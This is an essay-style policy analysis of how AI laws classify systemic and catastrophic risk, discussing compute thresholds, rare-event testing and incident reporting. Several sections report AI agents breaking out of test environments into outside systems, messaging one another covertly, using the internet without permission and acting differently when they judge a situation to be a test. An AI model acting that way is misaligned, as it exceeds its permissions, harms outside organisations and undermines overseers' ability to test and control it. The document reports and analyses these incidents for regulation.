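Carey admits that the obvious remedy, extending the duties to everyone who builds on a powerful model, would burden small firms most, and that thousands of separate risk assessments would be hard to keep consistent. A lighter rule might work better. It could require firms that give a model in this class access to payments or to other companies' computers to tell the model's provider and report serious failures. The provider would then learn about uses it could not have tested in advance.

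### The same words in finance

Financial regulators used the term "systemic risk" before it appeared in the AI Act, and they mean something different by it. Carey quotes a standard definition by the economist George Kaufman and the law professor Kenneth Scott, who describe it as the chance that an entire system breaks down, rather than individual parts of it. Such a risk is evident when most of the parts get into trouble together. The danger comes from connections inside the system, such as the shared mortgage securities that bank supervisors overlooked before 2007.

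In the AI Act, the danger starts with the abilities of a single model and reaches society through the people who use or misuse it. This differs from the meaning of systemic risk in banking, and the two can give opposite results. Suppose 3,000 firms calculate wages with assistants built on the same 70-billion-parameter model, and a faulty update makes all of them underpay their staff in the same week. A bank supervisor would recognise this as systemic risk, because one hidden weakness causes many failures together. But the model would probably stay outside the Act's class, because it is below the threshold, has ordinary abilities and has fewer than 10,000 business users. A model that could design a dangerous virus would belong in the class even if it had only fifty customers.

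The Act's definition keeps part of the older idea, because the risk must be able to spread along the value chain. The bigger difference is in the evidence. Economists can study past banking crises, whereas Carey could fairly call the systemic risks of AI speculative in 2025. The summer's hacks have since shown that these models can harm outside organisations without anyone intending it. With four victims, the hacks were not a systemic crisis, but they are a better basis for assessing the risk than conjecture.

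### Khutsishvili on false certainty

Kristina Khutsishvili, an AI ethics researcher at Cambridge, comes to a similar conclusion in the Tech Policy Press commentary mentioned earlier. She argues that the Act's definition of risk assumes people can foresee harms and assign them probabilities. Models that behave unpredictably in complicated social settings do not fit that assumption, so a tidy legal category may give regulators more confidence than they should have.

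She also thinks the Act treats systemic risk as a technical property of the model, so firms will run technical tests and neglect the institutions that determine whether harm happens. A hospital with trained staff and a working complaints system may use the same model far more safely than one without them.

The recital she quotes as evidence partly contradicts her. It lists misuse, access to tools, and release and distribution strategies as influences on systemic risk, and most of these depend on what people do with a model. Her criticism fits Article 51 better, since a count of training operations contains no information about hospitals. She is also right that tests are easier to demand than good institutions. Whether tests give false confidence depends on how people read the results, and a provider could report that it tested for four dangers and knows little about the rest.

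Khutsishvili recommends treating categories as provisional and revising them as knowledge improves. The Act partly allows this, because the Commission can change the threshold and the Annex XIII criteria without new legislation. It cannot change the definition of systemic risk this way.

### The case for a crude threshold

Carey complains that officials can establish high-impact capabilities only after developers or customers have used a model. This is largely true, but developers can estimate a model's training computation in advance, which is the best argument for the threshold. A company that plans to train a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens knows before it begins that it will pass 10^25 floating-point operations, so it can prepare its tests and security while the model is still in training.

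Outsiders can check the figure too. If a company trains a model continuously for 30 days on 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the chips will perform about 1.04 × 10^25 operations in total. An inspector could compare the company's declaration with its chip purchases, electricity bills and rental contracts, but no similar records exist for the probability that a model will help someone attack a power station.

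However, the system currently relies on companies to report themselves. In an open letter described in Uuk's newsletter, three civil society groups urge the EU to build the capacity to verify the computation and test results that providers report. Without that capacity, the threshold's main advantage is mostly theoretical.

Other parts of the scheme correct some of the errors. The Commission can designate a small model with unusual abilities, and a provider can rebut the classification of a large model without them. The Commission can also raise the threshold as computation grows, or lower it as training methods improve. These corrections take longer than applying the threshold, and each requires officials to judge capabilities, with the difficulties Carey describes. But a provider near the threshold at least knows what to expect, and officials can concentrate on a few doubtful models.

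Carey is right that more computation does not necessarily mean more risk. A screening rule can tolerate this if mistakes are easy to correct. If the rule wrongly includes a harmless model, its provider has to spend some months on testing. Missing a dangerous model could do much greater harm to other people, so it makes sense to set the threshold fairly low and let providers argue that their models should be exempt.

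### Whether a two-way split is still risk-based

AI systems have four risk classes, while a general-purpose model is either in the systemic-risk class or outside it. Drawing on Ebers, Carey argues that this split abandons the central idea of risk-based regulation, that duties should rise in proportion to risk. The European Parliament's research service also describes the Act as regulating systems by their risks and models by their capabilities, as if these were separate methods.

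The doubt is justified for entry to the class. A model can enter without anyone having identified a risk it poses or estimated the probability or severity of any harm, and risk becomes relevant only if the provider contests the presumption. "Advanced models" would therefore be a more accurate name than "models with systemic risk".

Once a model is in the class, its regulation is risk-based. Providers have to find out what the model could do, estimate how serious that would be and choose safeguards to match. The threshold on training operations therefore works like an age limit for medical screening. A clinic may invite everyone over 50 without believing they are all ill, because age is easy to check and the examination comes afterwards. This supports the threshold only if the examination is good, and here providers mostly examine their own models. It is harder to say whether such an examination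 can prevent a catastrophe.

A single threshold is still a blunt way to set duties. A model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 operations and one trained with a hundred times as many have the same duties under Article 55, although the Code lets providers adjust the depth of their work. Banking rules, by contrast, sort the world's most important banks into groups by size, connections and other measures, and require more capital in the higher groups. EU lawmakers could likewise keep 10^25 as the entry point and add stricter duties, such as compulsory outside testing before release, above a second threshold. The Commission can move the present threshold by itself, but a new level of duties would probably need new legislation.

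## Whether risk classes can deal with rare catastrophes

The AI Act defines every risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. A tester can measure how often a recruitment tool wrongly rejects people by running it on thousands of applications, but nobody can measure in this way how often an AI model will help someone start an epidemic, because that has never happened.

### A ranking that depends on a guess

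Suppose an authority compares two systems. Over the next year, system A has a 1 in 100 chance of harming 1,000 people, and system B has a 1 in 100,000 chance of harming 10 million. Multiplying the chance by the number of people gives an expected toll of 10 people for A and 100 for B, so B seems ten times as risky.

The figure for A might come from records of similar systems, but the figure for B can only be an expert's guess. Suppose the guess could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction.

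| Chance that B harms 10 million people | Expected toll |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |

B could be a tenth as risky as A or a thousand times as risky. An official who puts B in the higher class relies on the guess, and multiplying more carefully would not help.

The authority may still be able to choose precautions. If it values each harm avoided at €1 million, a precaution that removed the danger from B would be worth between €1 million and €10 billion. A precaution that cost €500,000 would be worthwhile at every probability in the table, and one that cost €20 billion would not be worthwhile at any. If the cost falls within that range, as it might for delaying a profitable model by several months, whether the precaution is worthwhile depends on the probability, which nobody knows.

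### How many tests it would take

A provider could try to replace the guess with tests. If a system fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that the system fails less than once in 100,000 trials, the provider needs about 300,000 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, it needs about 474,000 trials in total.

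This might be easy for software that classifies a photograph in a fraction of a second, but it is much harder for an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself. If each task takes ten hours, a tester running 1,000 copies at once would need about four months.

Even a successful test would not show that the agent is safe enough. If customers give the agent a million tasks a day, a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 still allows ten failures a day. If any of those failures could be a catastrophe, and society wants the yearly chance of one to be below 1 in 100,000, the agent would have to fail less than once in about 37 trillion tasks. Showing this would take some 110 trillion trials.

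The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. AI agents have already violated the first assumption. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that were supposed to work separately but found a way to leave one another messages sharing what they had discovered. Thousands of such trials may provide much less evidence than the same number of independent ones.

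The assumption about real use is also doubtful, because a model may behave differently when it classifies a situation as a test. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic reports that two of its newer models took seriously harmful actions in a simulation only after stating that the situation was not real. Because those statements were correct, the company is cautious about what the models' behaviour implies for the real world.

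### Certifying a failure rate

Aircraft engineers must keep the probability of failure for functions such as flight control below 1 in a billion per hour of operation. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a similar system for AI. A public authority would set a maximum failure rate and the range of conditions in which it applies. Before putting the system into use, the developer would have to show statistically that it stays below that rate.

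Their example is a car's emergency braking system, which must recognise pedestrians despite glare, a scratched lens or an ageing sensor. The testing tool takes a picture that the system classifies correctly, makes many slightly altered copies, and records the system's confidence in the most plausible wrong answer for each copy. If these scores follow a bell curve, the tool can estimate how often an altered picture would cause an error, even if none did during the test. It averages the results over many pictures and adds a margin of error.

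This proposal's best feature is that it separates the political decision from the measurement. The authority, instead of the provider, would decide how much risk is acceptable and would have to publish that number first, so people could argue about it. An outsider could repeat the test.

The proposal is much less convincing for very small probabilities. Levy and Perl calculate the margin of error with Hoeffding's inequality, which they say a developer can use to work out the number of samples in advance. For a margin of 1 in a billion at 99% confidence, a developer would need about 2.3 × 10^18 pictures. Checking them at a million a second would take about 73,000 years. A formula better suited to rare events would reduce this to about 4.6 billion tests without a failure, which is still far too many for an agent that spends hours on each task.

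Estimating rare errors from a bell curve needs fewer tests but is not precise enough to measure a probability of 1 in a billion. In one check on a language model, the tool estimated that the model would handle 94.44% of altered sentences correctly, and the true figure was 94.61%. The estimate is good enough for most purposes, but the gap of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times as large as that probability.

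Levy and Perl also acknowledge that the certificate does not cover deliberate attacks or conditions outside the tested range, and that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness. They note that results from language models often don't follow the bell curve the method needs, and that the braking system is only an illustration, since they have not yet certified a real product. Their method may eventually work for brakes, but the catastrophes people fear most from AI involve language models, deliberate misuse and unfamiliar situations.

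### Why a clean record is weak evidence

Sceptics can point out that older regulators had the same difficulty with rare events. Black and Baldwin note that regulators talk about "risk" in very different situations. Some regulators can estimate probabilities from many past incidents. Others deal with events too rare for a reliable estimate, or with dangers whose probability cannot be estimated at all.

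Regulators also depend on estimates from the firms they supervise. Black and Baldwin found that polluting firms in England and Ireland often did their own quantitative risk assessments. An inspector can check such an assessment later by measuring the chimney's emissions. But if an AI provider puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10 million, and the real chance is 1 in 1,000, several decades could pass without anything to prove the estimate wrong.

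Every uneventful release makes the next one seem safer, though it should give little reassurance. Under the formula for testing, ten releases without a disaster show with 95% confidence only that the chance of a disaster per release is below about 26%. But the provider's managers will remember ten successes, and competitors will be preparing their own releases.

Political pressure also pushes regulators to do too little about rare catastrophes. Black and Baldwin observe that politics often decides how much risk a regulator tolerates. Before a catastrophe, firms can complain about the cost of precautions, while the future victims don't yet know they will be harmed. Bank supervisors faced this problem before 2007, even though they had a long history of bank failures to learn from.

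### Classes that do not need a probability

Optimists answer that a risk class can depend on what a system is able to do. Laboratories already classify viruses this way. They handle Ebola under the strictest containment because of what the virus does to people, without first estimating the chance that a particular researcher will let it out. The AI Act's systemic-risk class similarly uses training computation as a sign of capability, and under the Code of Practice, developers then assess what the model can do.

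Capabilities are also much easier to test than catastrophes. A tester can build a well-defended network and let a model try to break into it fifty times. If the model succeeds ten times, the provider knows it has that capability without running 300,000 trials.

Severity alone can also justify some duties. Gasiola and colleagues read the Act as putting severity before probability, which would allow strict rules for an unlikely disaster. The authority could therefore require strong security for system B before anyone knew which row of the table was correct.

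Severity can't be the only condition, however, because almost any product could conceivably lead to a disaster. A translation program might mistranslate a diplomatic message and start a war. Capability tests help separate serious dangers from far-fetched ones by requiring evidence that the model can do the harmful thing. But testers can look only for dangers they have thought of, and a model that can't do something harmful when tested may be able to do it a few months later with better tools.

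Regulators could partly account for such changes. Black and Baldwin report that Canada's banking regulator, unlike most others, requires supervisors to record whether they expect a risk to rise or fall, and over what period. The AI Office could ask providers for a similar forecast. A model that can nearly carry out a dangerous attack would then get more attention if its abilities were improving quickly.

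### Precaution and preparedness

Scholars of governmentality have described ways of governing that do not depend on calculated risk. François Ewald, whose work on insurance treated risk as calculable, turned to precaution in *The Return of Descartes's Malicious Demon* (2002). Descartes imagined a demon deceiving him about everything, to find out what he could still know for certain. Ewald argues that under precaution, officials should reason similarly, imagining the worst that an apparently innocent activity could cause. People may then blame officials for ignoring suspicions as well as facts.

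Claudia Aradau and Rens van Munster applied this idea to counter-terrorism in *Governing Terrorism Through Risk* (2007). They argue that governments kept governing through risk even when they could no longer calculate it, using an approach the paper calls precautionary risk. Officials imagined the worst case, treated the damage as irreversible, aimed for zero risk and shifted the burden of proof to the people they suspected. This helped to justify surveillance and detention of people who had done nothing, a warning that precaution also harms people when the suspicion is wrong.

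Preparedness, as Stephen Collier and Andrew Lakoff describe it, starts by assuming that the disaster will happen. In *Distributed Preparedness* (2008), they trace it to American civil-defence planners in the early Cold War, who mapped what a nuclear bomb would do to a city. The maps showed which services would be overwhelmed and what help the survivors would need. The planners did not need to know how likely an attack was, because they were looking for weaknesses in the response.

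The AI Act contains elements of all these approaches. Its bans resemble precaution because they apply without requiring anyone to estimate the probability of harm in each case, but most of them address harms that lawmakers already understood. For example, the ban on systems that generate intimate images without consent followed actual abuse. The ban on emotion recognition at work is closer to precaution, since one reason for it was doubt about the science.

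The duties for general-purpose models combine different approaches to risk. Entry to the systemic-risk class is precautionary, because a model above the threshold counts as dangerous until its provider shows otherwise. Once the model is in the class, the provider goes back to estimating and ranking risks. Hiring people to make the model misbehave is more like a civil-defence exercise.

Incident reports are the part of the Act closest to preparedness, since they can give early warning. Preparedness also includes planning what to do after a warning, but the Act does not require the AI Office to rehearse an emergency with providers, hospitals and power companies. Other EU laws require operators of critical infrastructure to plan for disruption, though nobody has to practise stopping an AI model that has spread to many companies' computers.

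### The escapes of 2026

The incidents in which AI models broke into outside systems during tests are the best available evidence on whether companies notice a dangerous tendency in time.

Anthropic described four incidents, one more than it had disclosed in July. It had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. At OpenAI, an internal research model that the company did not intend to release was mainly responsible. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Meta also said that one of its models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

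OpenAI missed a smaller warning before the incident it calls a "warning shot". In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. The managers who dealt with a related security problem in July did not know how significant what the team had seen was. The company fixed some of the weaknesses and restarted its tests, and within days agents were breaking into outside systems.

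Anthropic had also seen milder forms of the same behaviour in earlier models. It writes that its testing before release "did not anticipate" the incidents. In particular, it had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the situation was real.

Anthropic's figures also show why it is hard to state a probability, since the measured rates vary widely between settings. Its first search covered about 141,000 records of tests in which a model might have reached the internet, and found three incidents involving six test runs, or about 1 run in 23,500. The company later built a simulation with an impossible task and an automated tester that tried to provoke bad behaviour. Its worst-performing model took a seriously harmful action in 82% of 150 runs of that simulation. The same model never carried out the attack in a simplified version of the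 OpenAI incident.

These figures do not contradict one another, because they come from different tests and the first covers several models. Each describes how models behave in a particular situation. Combining them into one probability of harm would require knowing how often each situation will occur among millions of customers, and Anthropic says it doesn't know how often the conditions in its simulation arise in real use.

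The incidents did reveal a pattern: at both companies, agents that could not finish a task by permitted means had begun to look for other means. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed during the incident were among those 198. Testers can now set impossible tasks and see whether the agent stops, but they learned to look for this only after agents had broken into other organisations' computers.

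### What a risk class would have caught

The Act's high-risk list would not have helped, because testing a model's hacking ability is not a listed use. The systemic-risk class matched the danger much better. It covers the leading models of both companies, and the Code of Practice requires signatories to assess the risks of cyberattacks and loss of control.

Lawyers doubt that the Act covers testing before release, and some remedies make little sense for an unreleased model. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, quotes a Commission spokesman saying it can restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, but it can't recall a model that no customer has. The AI Office seems to recognise the problem. Constantin reports that the office asked in its first requests for information whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

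A simple rule about isolating test environments would probably have prevented more harm than a better estimate of risk. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. A law could require a second team to confirm the isolation before every test in which a model has hacking tools and its usual safeguards are off. The check would take little effort compared with the damage it could prevent, so it would be worthwhile even if a catastrophe were very unlikely. OpenAI's case is harder because its agents exploited flaws in the barriers themselves, which a check at the start might not have revealed.

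Incident reporting has also been uneven. The European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), draft guidance on high-risk systems, quotes the Act's definition of a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. A near miss does not clearly count, even if it gives the best warning of a later disaster. The guidance does not cover incidents with general-purpose models, which come under Article 55.

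OpenAI's incident reporting shows how much depends on the provider's judgement. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) describes an incident in May in which thousands of the company's agents allegedly took control of a German website. OpenAI filed a report, but The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the Commission would not say when. The date matters because providers must report "without undue delay". In another case, the company filed no formal report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* explains that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a provider has to report it.

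The Commission has tried to make reporting less threatening. Its template makes clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A clear duty to report near misses, such as any escape from a test environment, would probably help more. The AI Office could then look for patterns before anyone is hurt.

### Defining catastrophe by its size

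American states have chosen a different starting point. California's *SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

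The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives New York's RAISE Act the same definition. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the original version set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries. New York adopted California's threshold of more than 50 without new evidence that harm becomes catastrophic at that point, but the change at least lets companies follow one definition.

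A fixed threshold for harm makes the law clearer than the AI Act's broad definition of systemic risk, but it still requires judging probability, because the risk must be "foreseeable and material". The threshold also excludes harm that adds up slowly. If a model contributed to 60 separate incidents with one death each, none would reach the threshold.

Both laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and they set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The plan must cover models used only inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Large developers must also regularly send the state a summary of these internal risks. This makes the state laws better suited than the AI Act to the kind of model involved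 in the OpenAI incident.

California's law was already in force that summer but did not prevent the incidents, and companies might not have had to report them. In California and New York, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's attempt to deceive its developer can also count, but only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke deception. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its cases. Developers have 15 days to report a critical incident in California and 72 hours in New York, but neither deadline applies to an event outside the definition.

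### Approval before release, and bans

Senator Adam Schiff's proposed MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The bill had not become law by early December. It would take the final decision away from the company that profits from the release, which answers one of the sceptics' main complaints. But officials would need tests that can distinguish dangerous models from safe ones, and Anthropic's experience suggests that such tests can miss serious problems. The incidents of 2026 also happened before release, so the approval requirement would have applied too late to prevent them.

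In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that would ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development. A ban on superintelligence doesn't require an estimate of how often a model will fail. The bill comes closest to Ewald's idea of precaution, because its supporters want to act on the worst case before anyone can show how likely it is.

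It is hard to decide which systems to ban. A ban on superintelligence alone might apply only once a company had built it, while a ban on precursors could cover useful systems. *Reason* magazine made the second objection in November 2026, in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. Supporters can reply that losing some useful systems is acceptable if the danger is real. Whether it is acceptable depends on the same unknown probability as the ranking of system B, although someone who thinks the harm would be irreversible may accept a ban at a much lower probability.

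| Legal design | What officials must know in advance | Cost if they are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| EU systemic-risk class | Which models are most capable, and which dangers to test for | Unnecessary tests, or a dangerous model that passes its provider's own assessment |
| California and New York laws | How large a harm must be, and which harms are foreseeable | Unnecessary paperwork, or warning signs too small to report |
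| Approval before release | Which test results show that a model is too dangerous | Useful models arrive late, or people trust an approved model too much |
| Ban on superintelligence | Where to draw the line before anyone crosses it | People lose the benefits, or a developer crosses the line undetected or abroad |

A government could combine these designs by requiring isolation and incident reports from every developer of advanced models, and approval only for models that show a particular dangerous ability. Officials would then need the most reliable knowledge only for the decisions that impose the greatest burdens. This would still be risk-based regulation, but a model's class would depend on evidence of its abilities instead of a guess about the probability of a catastrophe.

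### Whether catastrophe crowds out present harms

Critics of this discussion worry that imagined disasters draw attention away from people AI is already harming. A story about millions of deaths attracts more attention than a rejected job applicant or a wrongly accused benefit claimant. Fry's point that officials neglect harms they can't easily calculate makes this more troubling, because catastrophes get attention even though they are also hard to calculate.

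The EU's timetable seems to support the critics, because the duties for general-purpose models began more than two years before the high-risk duties that would protect job applicants. However, there is little evidence that fear of catastrophe delayed the high-risk duties.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Reading about catastrophic risks from AI made people more concerned about those risks but no less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence that the public can worry about both kinds of harm, but weaker evidence that regulators can address both, because they have to divide a fixed number of staff and hours between them.

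In the EU, work on catastrophic risks competes less with work on other harms than it could, because the AI Office supervises the most capable models and national authorities will supervise most high-risk systems, so the two usually draw on different staff. The competition is more serious inside the AI Office, which also has to deal with biased or manipulative models. If the office published how many staff hours it spent on each kind of harm, critics could check whether work on catastrophic risks was crowding out the rest.
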